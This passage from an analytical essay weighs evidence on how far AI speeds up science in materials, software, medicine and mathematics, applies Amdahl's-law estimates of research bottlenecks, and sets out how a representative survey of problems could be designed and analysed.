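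That is about one in 3,000, but nobody has tried to make most of the others, so it isn't a success rate. Other laboratories had made the 736 compounds independently, so they are evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but not that its predictions helped anyone discover them.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted compounds contained rare radioactive elements, which would make them impractical for most purposes. Even a stable crystal is useful to a battery maker only if it also conducts well, lasts for years and is cheap to produce in large amounts.

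Robots could make the testing faster. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that rate, one laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt GNoME's 380,000 most stable structures. A hundred laboratories would need about three years, so for compounds that robots can handle, money limits testing more than time does.

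However, a group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the A-Lab's results and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, which the software had apparently misidentified as the intended ordered crystals. If they are right, the robots sped up mixing and heating powders but did not solve the harder problem of identifying the products. Better reasoning about the existing X-ray measurements might solve it, though some samples may need more precise measurements.

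DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to work best where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardised. An agent can then choose an experiment, run it and use the result to choose the next one. This automation helps much less in a field that depends on a rare material or a large shared instrument. Tomašev and colleagues cite rare earth metals, which come from a few suppliers, and particle physics experiments, which take years to build.

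### Five fields side by side

The table compares the fields in the same terms. The third column is partly judgement, because only the software studies measured how a gain shrank from one step to the next.

| Field | Step that sped up | Likely next limit | Effect on final results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record graphs | Finding networks | Ideas for the oldest records, and explanations of new ones | 192 replacements in about nine months |
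| Software | Writing code | Human review, releasing products and finding users | 30% more releases, no matching rise in early app use |
| AI research | Coding and running experiments | Computing power or research judgement | No sustained twofold acceleration found at Anthropic |
| Medicine | Predicting protein structures and designing molecules | Trials in people | One small phase II trial with encouraging results, no measured rise in approved drugs |
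| Materials | Predicting crystals | Making them, identifying them and finding a use | No measured rise in useful materials |

Gains from AI carried through to the final result most clearly where a computer could both produce and check that result, as the problem-by-problem view would predict. But the fields also differ in how long people have used AI and how long a result takes to appear. People can submit a new graph the day they find it. A successful drug designed in 2026 won't reach patients until about 2034 if it spends the usual 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline. The lack of extra medicines today is therefore weak evidence of how many AI will eventually produce.

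Adoption takes time within a field too. He and colleagues found that developers' gains grew with their own use of AI over about nine months. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of a similar rise to better models, because the gains of early Claude Code adopters jumped when a new model came out. Output could keep growing without better AI if He and colleagues are right, whereas the explanation from Demirer and colleagues would make the rise closer to a direct return to intelligence. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects because the firm's records don't show which model each developer used.

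More computing power could also produce some of the same gains. Laboratories that buy more chips can run more experiments even without help from AI, and a mathematician with a faster computer can search more networks. Few of these records show how much computing each result used. OpenAI's count of about 4,000 mathematical problems is also hard to interpret because nobody knows how much progress people would have made on those problems in the same time.

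Finally, OpenAI and Anthropic sell the systems whose effects they measure, and they choose what to measure and when to publish. Their figures aren't necessarily too high, and Anthropic published one that makes its product look less impressive. But the firm that He and colleagues studied set a better example by giving its records to outside researchers and taking no part in the analysis. The researchers were able to report both the doubled output and the doubled load on reviewers.

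## What researchers say limits them

Researchers' own accounts can show where the time in a project went, unlike counts of papers or software releases. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) combines such accounts with published measurements of how much AI and robots speed up research. It divides a biomedical project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval, running the experiments, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing the paper and getting it published. It classes running the experiments as physical work and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

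They also defined three levels of AI. At the lowest, people do everything without general-purpose AI. At the next, AI does parts of each task and people make the main decisions. For example, it might suggest small changes to a standard protocol. At the maximum level, AI designs the whole experiment and needs little or no supervision. Cognitive and physical ability can reach different levels, so a laboratory might have a highly capable AI scientist but no robots.

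### Where the estimates come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues found 20 speed-up figures in 16 publications and chose round numbers based on them. They estimate that current AI could make both cognitive and physical tasks about twice as fast. For the maximum level of AI, they use speed-ups of 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones.

The cognitive figures fall into two groups. Five are between 1.3 and 3, and mostly come from people who used AI as an assistant for work such as consulting, writing or programming. The other three are above 100 and come from cases where the AI did the whole job. For example, one system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours.

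The largest speed-up figures also depend on how time is counted. A system called BioResearcher took about 8 hours to complete a computer-based research project that usually takes 7 to 14 weeks. That is 150 to 300 times faster if every hour of those weeks is counted, including nights and weekends, but 35 to 70 times faster if each week is counted as 40 working hours.

Some of the figures for physical work are projections. An automated protein-engineering project actually took six months, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months by ordinary methods. Its researchers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

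Speeding up one task can also speed up the whole project by much less. A company that runs a robotic laboratory for remote customers claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster than usual. But by its own figures, the time to publication falls only from 1.96 years to one year.

### A three-year project

To combine the tasks, Hebenstreit and colleagues use a version of Amdahl's law with a fixed delay:

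research time = (time that can shrink / speed-up) + time that can't shrink

They apply it to an imaginary 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments. Three of the 12 months go to waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth, that no robot can speed up.

| | Today's laboratory | Laboratory work 2 times as fast | Laboratory work 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
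| Today's thinking | 36 months | 31.5 months | 27.4 months |
| Thinking 2 times as fast | 24 months | 19.5 months | 15.4 months |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 12.2 months | 7.7 months | 3.6 months |

In the best case, the project runs 10 times as fast as today and takes 3.6 months, 3 of which are spent waiting for biological processes. Even infinitely fast thinking and robots would make it only 12 times as fast as today. The limit would be lower for a project on whole animals, where waiting takes up more of the time.

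However, the calculation assumes today's research methods. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that AI could replace some experiments with simulations, or choose experiments better so that fewer are needed. The three-month limit therefore applies only to research done with today's methods.

### What eight researchers thought of the estimates

Hebenstreit and colleagues then sent an online questionnaire to researchers who had led biomedical studies published in leading journals, including *Nature* and *Immunity*. Eight replied, each about one of their own projects. They said how long each task had taken and whether the maximum speed-up (25 times for experiments, 100 times for everything else) was plausible for it. The projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the imaginary project.

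| Task | Average time | Speed-up too high | Speed-up plausible or too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 19.9 months | 7 | 1 |
| Getting the paper published | 13.6 months | 3 | 5 |
| Analysing data | 12.4 months | 3 | 5 |
| Writing the paper | 7.1 months | 2 | 6 |
| Interpreting results | 5.9 months | 5 | 3 |
| Designing experiments | 4.6 months | 7 | 0 |
| Forming hypotheses | 3.8 months | 7 | 1 |
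| Reviewing what is known | 2.9 months | 5 | 3 |
| Getting ethics approval | 2.3 months | 1 | 6 |

The researchers doubted the speed-up figures most for forming hypotheses, designing experiments and running experiments, and least for paperwork. But those who were sceptical may still have expected large speed-ups. Of the 21 sceptical answers about those first three tasks, 15 called the speed-up a "moderate" overestimate, an answer that even someone who expected thinking to go 50 times as fast might have chosen.

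Their optimism about paperwork also depended on other people, because the questionnaire asked them to imagine that ethics committees, reviewers and editors all had the same AI and were trying to hand work over to it. Peer review, for example, took 17 weeks in one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. Most of the delay is waiting, so a faster reviewer would help only if journals changed how they work.

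The next table shows how much this matters by applying the maximum speed-ups to the researchers' own timelines for their average project. In the second and third rows, a quarter of the laboratory time can't shrink, as in the imaginary project.

| What speeds up | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 months | None |
| All nine tasks | 6 months | 12 times |
| All except ethics approval and publication | 22 months | 3.3 times |
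| All except ethics approval, publication and experiments | 36 months | 2 times |

If ethics committees and journals kept their present pace, they would account for about 16 of the 22 months in the third row, and biological waiting for only 5. Classing publication as a cognitive task hides this by treating time spent waiting for other people as thinking that AI could speed up. But a project can share its results as a preprint, so the wait for a journal needn't delay other researchers' work.

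### The limits they rated

The questionnaire also listed twelve possible limits on how much AI could accelerate research. The researchers rated each from insignificant to crucial, and two of the limits received only seven ratings.

| Possible limit | Major or crucial | Moderate | Minor or insignificant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake by the scientific community | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Human ethical judgement | 5 | 1 | 2 |
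| Biological and physical time | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Input data | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptation of institutions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Human accountability | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Testing results by experiment | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Safety and security | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Managing large amounts of data | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Human strategic direction | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Coordinating the people involved | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Resources and infrastructure | 2 | 3 | 2 |

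Uptake by the scientific community is the only limit that all eight researchers rated as at least moderate. This is odd, because they had been asked in the questionnaire to assume that everyone had the AI and was using it. They may have doubted that assumption, or thought that scientists would still need time to trust the tools and absorb the results. Only two called uptake crucial, though, while three said that of biological and physical time.

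The eight researchers disagreed about nearly everything else. Their ratings of biological time and input data both ranged from insignificant to crucial, probably in part because their projects differed. One researcher had to take blood from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after a treatment. The problem-by-problem view predicts such differences within one domain, although the researchers may also have used the rating scale differently.

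### Dividing fields into shares

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to whole fields. He is an engineer who works on turbulence, and he divides whatever slows a field into five parts:

- deep intelligence, such as insight and theory
- routine work, such as cleaning data and writing simple code
- experiments and data
- infrastructure and capital
- verification, including safety certification and peer review.

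He thinks AI mainly speeds up the first two, along with some of the experiments and verification. He guesses that intelligence and routine work make up about 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, and that AI can address about 30% of the bottleneck in commercial aviation. Even infinitely fast AI would then speed up progress by at most 10 times in mathematics (1 / (1 − 0.9)) and about 1.4 times in aviation (1 / (1 − 0.3)).

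| Field | Share AI can speed up | Result if that share goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| Commercial aviation | 30% | 1.37 times | 1.42 times | 1.43 times |

For drugs, materials and fusion he gives no shares, though he expects making and testing a drug to go on taking years.

The shares are guesses, and an error in them changes the limit much more in mathematics than in aviation. If the true share in mathematics is 80%, the limit falls to 5, and if it is 99%, the limit rises to 100. In aviation, raising the share from 20% to 40% only moves the limit from 1.25 to 1.7. So we can be fairly confident that aviation would gain much less than mathematics on these assumptions, but the tenfold figure for mathematics is little more than an illustration.

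Duraisamy warns that the share of work AI can speed up could rise once AI gets past some threshold. If regulators came to accept simulations in place of many flight tests, and this raised the share in aviation from 30% to 60%, the limit would be a 2.5-fold speed-up. He nonetheless says that aviation could "under no circumstances" speed up tenfold, which is stronger than his caveat allows. A tenfold gain would require AI to speed up at least 90% of the work, including building factories and replacing aircraft. That seems unlikely for a long time, but it is possible under the formula.

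He also doubts that AI will take over all the work he classes as intelligence. AI learns best where success is clear and easy to check, as in chess. In his own field of turbulence, he says, even the goal is unclear. For a drug, someone has to decide how to weigh effectiveness against side effects, cost and access before an AI can optimise it.

A field may also look easy for AI because people have already done the slow part. Duraisamy guesses that the measurements behind AlphaFold took about 100,000 years of doctoral students' work.

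### A map of missing tools

A wider list comes from a non-profit that sets up teams to build tools for science. Convergent Research's *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, released in April 2025, matches gaps in research with tools, data or techniques that might fill them. It covers 20 fields and proposes more than 200 such capabilities, ranging from cheaper tests for lead in blood to putting people into cryosleep for journeys between stars. Three of them show how different the gaps are:

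- Materials scientists lack a shared record of how people have made each material, including the attempts that failed. AI could collect recipes from published papers, but researchers seldom publish their failures.
- Geologists learn about the earliest Earth from tiny crystals called zircons, which individual graduate students gather by hand. The proposal is to search for them as steadily as a diamond company would and then screen huge numbers. Better reasoning might suggest where to look, but someone or something would still have to dig.
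- Engineers need better mathematical models of turbulent flow. Here more reasoning could supply much of what is missing, although someone would have to test the models against real flows.

The map draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists, technologists and people who build research organisations, but Convergent Research says it is "not by any means a comprehensive survey". It can't be used to estimate what share of problems are bottlenecked, because it includes only gaps that may need a coordinated team to build a medium-sized piece of infrastructure. It leaves out problems that need only a clever idea, problems that no tool could solve, and problems that are progressing well.

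Marblestone and Gamick (2025), in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, explain how the non-profit they founded chooses its projects. They ask scientists structured questions about what is missing, then discard anything that a university, company or government laboratory could do. When they started, they looked for projects that 10 to 30 people could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. They estimate that science lacks perhaps 100 to 200 basic capabilities of this kind.

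At those prices, building all of them would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion, much less than the big technology companies spend on AI. So money could remove these bottlenecks if the projects worked. But Marblestone and Gamick searched for obstacles that a project of this size could remove, so we can't infer that most obstacles in science would be as cheap to remove.

The number of bottlenecks also depends on how people count them. As a rule of thumb, Nintil's *2021 Bottlenecks in Science and Technology Workshop* counts something as one bottleneck if a single project could reasonably solve it together with everything it depends on. By this rule, five bottlenecks could count as one if a larger project could solve them all, even with no change in the science.

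One of Convergent Research's choices complicates Duraisamy's guess about mathematics. Early on, its founders identified Lean, a proof-checking language, as worth supporting, even though many mathematicians need only pen and paper. Lean has since become important to AI systems that prove theorems. A field made up almost entirely of thinking can still lack infrastructure, and building it can make the thinking more productive. However, this is only one success, reported by the people who picked it.

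### How experts can be wrong about their own obstacles

Experts know what slows their current approach, but they may not see a different one. Over the past two decades, the cost of sequencing a million letters of DNA has fallen from more than $5,000 to less than a cent. Marblestone and Gamick point out that this made possible many kinds of research that earlier sequencing specialists hadn't anticipated. At the start of that period, many biologists could have named the cost of sequencing as a limit, but few could have said which problems they would be able to work on once it fell.

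Experts can also share a mistaken belief about what is achievable. According to Convergent Research's *Scientific Roadmapping*, finding such beliefs is one purpose of talking to researchers at length. A questionnaire asking how much faster each existing task could go is unlikely to reveal them, because the question assumes that every task is necessary.

All eight of Hebenstreit and colleagues' respondents described a project that had been published in a leading journal, so the survey didn't cover projects that teams gave up because nobody could think of a good experiment. It may therefore underestimate how often ideas are the bottleneck. The respondents also saw a summary of the published speed-ups before answering, which may have pulled their judgements towards those figures.

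Enthusiasts have the opposite weakness. Someone who knows AI well but has never run a clinical study may overlook how long it takes to draw blood from 200 people. People who want to fund or build a solution also have a reason to describe the obstacle as one it would remove. Convergent Research has raised more than $300 million for its projects and uses the map to attract more funders. The gaps on the map may still be real, but this interest is a reason to ask researchers with no stake in the projects whether they would use the tools.

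The two groups may also mean different things by intelligence. A chemist who says better algorithms would hardly help may be thinking of a program that makes slightly better predictions from the same data. An AI forecaster may be imagining a system that also finds new data, repairs instruments and decides which products to develop. They could agree about every step of the work and still disagree about whether intelligence is the bottleneck.

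Even an accurate timeline can misidentify the obstacle. One of the eight researchers wrote that the team had spent 12 months of laboratory time trying to optimise the wrong thing. In the survey, those months count as running experiments, a task that nearly everyone doubted could be sped up much. But better judgement at the start could have saved all 12 months without making any experiment faster. The researcher wasn't sure that AI would have noticed the mistake, and worried that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money on such a mistake even faster.

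## How to survey a representative sample of problems

To find out what share of problems people would solve faster with more intelligence, someone would have to draw problems at random from across technology and rate how much intelligence limits progress on each one. Nobody seems to have published such a survey. Eight researchers who each describe one successful project can't show what that share is.

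The nearest precedent comes from Japan, where government researchers have asked experts about future technologies roughly every five years since 1971. The fifth survey, in 1991, covered 1,149 topics, and 2,385 people replied. NISTEP, the science policy institute that now runs the series, lists "constraints on realization" among the questions. By its count, most respondents cited technological constraints for 83% of the topics and cost for 32%. But a technological constraint could be a missing idea or a missing measurement, so we can't infer how many topics needed better reasoning.

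Newer projects also lack a representative sample of problems. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charting AI’s Role in Scientific Discovery* describes a study of five fields, including mathematics, neurodegenerative diseases and automated laboratories, with findings planned for late 2026. The organisation says it is unclear whether bottlenecks are consistent across fields. It picked the five fields by hand, partly because progress in them could have unusually large effects. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a representative survey of American professors, which misses any problem that no professor works on. In *Braver, Newer Science*, a set of slides from the funder Schmidt Sciences, Mahesh asks who will build an equivalent of Epoch AI for science.

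Anyone designing a proper survey would have to make several choices, and invented numbers are enough to show how much each one matters.

### What counts as one problem

Suppose every goal has four routes, and each route independently has a 75% chance of being bottlenecked. A survey of routes would find that 75% are bottlenecked. But a goal is bottlenecked only if all four of its routes are, so a survey of goals would find that about 32% (0.75⁴) are bottlenecked.

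A survey's results also depend on how broad its goals are. Jones notes that the outcome of research could be as narrow as one protein's structure, somewhat broader, like a drug for a specific cancer, or as broad as human longevity. If each necessary step has an independent 10% chance of being bottlenecked, a goal with ten steps has a 65% chance of containing at least one bottleneck. Two surveys could therefore disagree just because one team wrote broader goals.

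Individual problems are a better unit to rate than whole domains. Rating domains would be quicker, but a single rating for medicine would average the COVID vaccines with a drug for ageing. Each problem does have to be written as a goal that people can check. Some of the topics in NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) meet this condition, such as a car engine with 50% energy efficiency, or a battery that stores at least 1 kWh per kilogram and delivers at least 1 kW per kilogram. Another topic, a social consensus on the relationship between people and machines, does not, because nobody could say for certain when it had been reached.

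Raters could then list the routes they know for each problem and base their rating on the fastest one. This would keep a slow route from counting against a problem that has a faster one.

### Where to find the problems

A random sample needs a sampling frame, the list from which someone draws the cases. Every available list leaves out some kinds of problem.

| List | What it covers well | What it leaves out |
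|---|---|---|
| Patent domains | Technologies in which people have already invented a lot | Trade secrets, pure science, and goals towards which nobody has invented anything |
| Lists of open problems | Clearly stated questions that experts find interesting | Problems that people solved quickly, and untidy engineering work |
| Funded projects | Work that looked promising to a funder | Ideas that funders rejected or nobody proposed, and most private research |
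| Groups of related papers | Active published research in every field | Company research, and questions too new or neglected to have many papers |
| Stated social goals | Problems that matter to the public or to governments | Obscure technical problems, and goals that planners think are hopeless |

The 1,757 patent domains would cover the widest range of existing technology, but each contains many problems. The Japanese topics are closer to the size of a single problem. For the 2019 survey, 74 experts wrote 702 topics, but they chose topics they considered vital and thought people would achieve by 2050, so a sample from that list would include too few problems with severe bottlenecks. The Gap Map has a different bias because it includes only gaps that a coordinated team might fill.

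Published papers offer a much larger list. In *Keeping Pace with the Frontier*, Murdick and Klavans (2026) grouped papers that cite similar earlier work and found roughly 100,000 research communities, each with at least 25 papers. They argue that labels like "AI" and "quantum" cover separate problems that progress at different speeds. A surveyor could pick communities at random and ask their members what they are trying to achieve.

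These communities change quickly, though. In 2018 one of them worked on editing images with generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of AI models trained against each other. By 2021 it had split into groups working on video repair, biometric security and other subjects. A surveyor would have to draw the whole sample from a map made on one date. Otherwise, the same problem could enter twice under different names.

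Combining several lists would be safer than using one. A problem that appears on three lists has about three times the chance of selection as a problem on one, so it should count for a third as much in the results. The overlap between lists also gives a rough idea of how many problems they all miss. Suppose one list has 1,000 problems, another has 800, and 200 appear on both. The second list then contains a fifth of the problems on the first. If the lists are independent, it also contains about a fifth of all problems, so there are about 4,000 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because famous problems tend to appear on every list and some problems have never been written down.

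### Why lists of open and solved problems mislead

Suppose 100 easy problems and 100 stuck ones arise every year, and people solve each easy problem after 2 years and each stuck one after 20. At any moment, 200 easy problems (100 a year for 2 years) and 2,000 stuck ones (100 a year for 20 years) are open. A complete list of open problems would be about 91% stuck, although only half of all new problems are.

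On a list of recent solutions, by contrast, half are to stuck problems, because people solve 100 easy problems and 100 stuck ones each year. The share is lower if the number of new problems has been growing, because the stuck problems that people solve this year arose 20 years ago, when there were fewer new problems. If that number has grown by 5% a year, only about 29% of this year's solutions are to stuck problems. The share falls further if some stuck problems never get solved.

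To avoid both biases, a surveyor could choose a past year, list the problems people posed that year, and find out what happened to each one. The old Japanese surveys come close to this. The first, from 1971, had 644 topics, and nobody could remove the failures afterwards. NISTEP later judged that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had been at least partly realised. That figure is a share of all the topics listed, but they were topics that experts had thought achievable.

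A list of today's open problems is the right sample for estimating what powerful AI would do to the problems that exist now, and in this example 91% of them really would be stuck. A forecast of technological progress over the next fifty years also has to count the easy problems that will arise and disappear in that time.

A survey based on open problems could also understate how useful AI is if more of the old problems need a slow experiment than a better idea, or overstate it if the reverse is true.

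### What to ask about each problem

It is more useful to ask how much a stated increase in intelligence would be expected to speed up progress on a problem over a stated period than to ask whether the problem is bottlenecked. A yes-or-no question with a cutoff at a tenfold speed-up would group a problem that AI could speed up 1.1 times with one that it could speed up ninefold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an estimate of the more useful kind. It forecasts a century of progress in a decade, assuming roughly 1,000 times as much AI research effort. But that is a single estimate for all technology, and a survey would need one for each problem.

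The question also has to specify what respondents should assume about the AI workers, as in Epoch AI's proposal, and about institutions. For example, the average project in the biomedical questionnaire would speed up much less if ethics committees and journals kept working at their present pace.

One estimate per problem can't show whether the speed-up levels off, so raters should give at least three. The table uses invented estimates to show how to read them.

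| Problem | 10 times the research labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a conjecture | 3 | 9 | 25 | Still rising |
| Design a better battery | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Levels off at a useful figure |
| Show that a drug slows ageing | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Levels off almost at once |

The survey could also separate the effect of more labour from the effect of better labour. Half of the questions could describe more AI researchers of the same ability, and half could describe researchers who make better choices. If ratings rise much more for better researchers, a lack of good ideas limits progress on the problem more than a lack of researchers does.

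Some goals may never be reached, with or without AI, and for these a ratio of two dates has no meaning. Raters could instead estimate the chance of success by a certain year with AI and without it. A rise from 2% to 30% by 2040 would be a large effect, even though failure would still be more likely than success. MEXT, Japan's science ministry, has offered "will not be realised" and "don't know" as answers in its questionnaire. Both would be useful here, because raters who think a goal is impossible would otherwise have to invent a date.

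### Choosing and checking the raters

For the twelfth Japanese survey, NISTEP (2024) let respondents choose which of 836 topics to answer. Respondents probably know more about the topics they choose, but they also mostly choose topics that interest them and may be too hopeful about those. A surveyor could instead assign problems at random among people with the relevant knowledge. Each problem might go to several specialists, someone from a neighbouring field and someone who knows what AI can do, none of whom stands to gain from the answer.

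Raters should answer before they see what anyone else thinks, because only independent answers can show how much the experts originally disagreed. The Japanese surveys use the Delphi method, in which organisers show respondents the group's results and ask the same questions again. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that this brought opinions closer together and moved the expected date two or three years later for about 20% of topics. The second answers may be better if people learned from the group, but people may also have just conformed.

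Agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two raters sort 100 problems into bottlenecked and not bottlenecked, and agree on 80 of them. If each rater calls 80 problems bottlenecked, they would agree on about 68 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If each rater had called 50 problems bottlenecked, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of 0.6.

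When raters estimate numerical speed-ups, their disagreement could create false evidence for the problem-by-problem view. Suppose every problem has a true speed-up of 5, but a typical rater is wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. About two thirds of the ratings would then fall between 1.7 and 15, so a plot of one rating per problem would show a wide spread even though the problems don't differ. Averaging the logarithms of nine independent ratings for each problem would narrow that range to between 3.5 and 7.2. The surveyor should then report how much of the variation is between problems and how much is between raters of the same problem.

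Averaging ratings doesn't remove errors that all the raters share. Suppose 10% of problems are bottlenecked, and raters classify 80% of problems correctly, whether bottlenecked or not. They would correctly label 8% of all problems as bottlenecked and wrongly label another 18%, for a total of 26%. Rating ten thousand problems instead of a hundred would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 26% instead of 10%.

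The best check is to compare the raters' forecasts with what happens, but this is hard to do for the speed-up itself. If people reach a goal in 2032 with AI, nobody will see when they would have reached it without AI. Raters could also forecast steps along the way, such as whether a battery will pass a stated test by the end of 2028. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% then scores 0.04 if the battery passes and 0.64 if it fails, so lower scores are better. A bad score would be a reason to give a rater's speed-up estimates less weight, though a good score wouldn't prove them right.

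Each forecast also needs a date, a test and someone to judge the result. Experts in the ninth Japanese survey judged which old topics had been realised, but they didn't compare the expected and actual years. The actual year was sometimes too hard to determine.

### How many problems to rate

If 40 problems in a random sample of 100 are bottlenecked, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 31% to 50%. This rules out 10% and 90%, but doesn't distinguish a third from nearly a half. If none of the 100 are bottlenecked, the true share could still be as high as about 3%.

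| Problems in the sample | 95% interval if 40% are bottlenecked | Largest share still plausible if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% to 50% | 3% |
| 400 | 35% to 45% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 | 38% to 42% | 0.2% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many problems. At nine ratings each, 400 problems would need 3,600 ratings. That is a lot of work, but 5,352 people replied to the 2019 Japanese survey.

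Comparing fields takes a much larger sample. If the surveyor divides 100 problems equally among ten fields and finds that four of the ten problems in one field are bottlenecked, the 95% confidence interval for that field runs from about 17% to 69%. Drawing some problems from every part of technology would also help keep the sample from being mostly software by chance. The surveyor could borrow the structure of an earlier Japanese survey by NISTEP, which divided 858 topics among 130 areas in 13 fields.

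No sample can prove a universal claim. Even if all 1,600 sampled problems turned out to be bottlenecked, one in a thousand of the rest might not be.

### What each answer predicts

The three answers predict different patterns of speed-ups. The numbers below are invented, but they show roughly what a survey of 100 problems might find if each answer were right.

| Answer | Below 2 | 2 to 10 | Above 10 | What happens with still more intelligence |
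|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded everywhere | 90 | 10 | 0 | Almost nothing |
| Bounded nowhere | 0 | 10 | 90 | Speed-ups keep rising |
| Bounded problem by problem | 35 | 40 | 25 | Some level off and others keep rising |

The speed-ups should cluster near one if progress is bottlenecked everywhere, cluster at a high figure if it is bottlenecked nowhere, and vary widely if the answer differs by problem.

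Some results would fit none of these neatly. If every speed-up levelled off at a factor of about 8, progress would be bounded everywhere, but AI would still transform technology. This is another reason to ask about several amounts of intelligence, because answers for only one amount wouldn't show whether speed-ups near 8 had levelled off or were still rising.

A wide spread in speed-ups wouldn't fully confirm the problem-by-problem view either, because the variation could be mostly between fields. If 90% of it were between fields, with large speed-ups for nearly every mathematical problem and small ones for nearly every medical problem, forecasters would need to know only which field a problem belongs to. If most of it were within fields, as with the Erdős problems, some of which one model solved every time and others never, they would have to look at each problem separately.

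### Weighting by value

Problems differ enormously in importance, so counting them equally could mislead. Suppose 90 of 100 problems are bottlenecked, but the other ten account for 60% of the total value of solving all 100. The bottlenecked share is then 90% by number but only 40% by value.

A small speed-up may also be worth a lot. Duraisamy says even his small speed-up for aviation, together with a 10% improvement in fuel efficiency, would transform the industry. The surveyor should therefore multiply each problem's speed-up by the value at stake, instead of counting every speed-up below some threshold as a failure.

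People will disagree about these values, because a cure for dementia is hard to compare with a faster chip. One solution is to publish the unweighted results alongside results weighted in several ways, such as by money, healthy years of life and the number of other problems a solution would help with. Adding up the values as if the problems were unrelated would also be a mistake, because slow progress in one field can limit the benefits of fast progress in another.

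Weighting also makes the results less precise. In the example, the ten valuable problems dominate the total, so the sample of 100 gives about as much information as an equally weighted sample of 26. A surveyor who cares mainly about value should include more of the valuable problems and correct for the oversampling afterwards.

### Shared bottlenecks

If a hundred medical problems were all waiting for faster clinical trials, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Suppose 100 problems fall into 20 groups of five, and ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is 100 divided by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which is 3, so the sample is worth about 33 independent problems. If 40% of the sampled problems are bottlenecked, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all problems widens from 31–50% to about 25–57%.

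Raters should name each problem's bottleneck as well as estimate its effect, so that the surveyor can count how many bottlenecks there are and how many problems each one holds back. A bottleneck that many problems share is a better target for funding or reform. If faster trials would help 30 of the 100 problems, one change to the rules for trials might do more than 30 separate research projects.

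The survey would also test a common explanation for slow progress. Renaissance Philanthropy, for example, thinks the main constraint on AI in science is shifting from model ability to data supply. If so, specialists in very different fields should independently name missing data as a constraint, and say less often than before that AI isn't capable enough.

### Bottlenecks that move

Relieving one bottleneck usually exposes another, so better equipment can speed up a project by a larger factor once AI has removed the reasoning time. Suppose a project takes 12 months, of which reasoning takes 6, making samples takes 4 and testing takes 2. Making samples ten times as fast would cut the project to 8.4 months, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If AI had already made the reasoning instantaneous, the same improvement would cut the project from 6 months to 2.4, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

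A single survey would miss how a problem's bottleneck changes over time. Raters could partly make up for this by also naming what would limit progress next if the current bottleneck were removed. They could also estimate how long each bottleneck would take to remove, since a shortage of technicians may disappear in two years while a shortage of particle accelerators may last for twenty.

Repeating the survey would be better still. The sixth Japanese survey is a model for this. Of its 1,072 topics, NISTEP kept 380 unchanged from the previous survey, modified 233 and added 459. Keeping about a third of the problems the same would show whether their bottlenecks had changed, and adding new ones would keep the sample up to date. Problems solved in the meantime would have to stay in the results, or the sample would have the same bias as lists of open problems.

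The answers might also become more spread out over time. NISTEP's *Perspectives of Science and Technology in the post COVID-19 era* found that after the pandemic, Japanese experts thought technologies they had expected early would tend to arrive even earlier, and those they had expected late even later. Better AI could have a similar effect if it mostly speeds up work on problems where progress is already fast.

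### Testing the ratings by experiment

Ratings are still opinions, so it would be useful to measure some of the speed-ups directly. Benjamin Jones proposes doing this field by field. Researchers would first define the outcome they want and list the tasks it requires. They would then compare people and AI on the quality and cost of each task to find the share of tasks that AI can take over. Finally, they would deliberately vary the inputs to different tasks and see how much the outcome changes, which would reveal θ, the strength of the bottleneck.

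He gives PaperBench as an example of the middle step. It divides the work of replicating 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks that people can grade separately, and the best AI system could do 21% of them. But replicating a paper is easier to grade than discovering something new, and most fields have no such list of tasks.

An average score on such a list can also mislead. An AI that does each of ten tasks correctly 90% of the time scores 90% on average, but if a single mistake ruins the project, it succeeds only about 35% of the time. For work like designing a rocket, Jones therefore wants benchmarks that penalise weak steps more heavily than an exam would.

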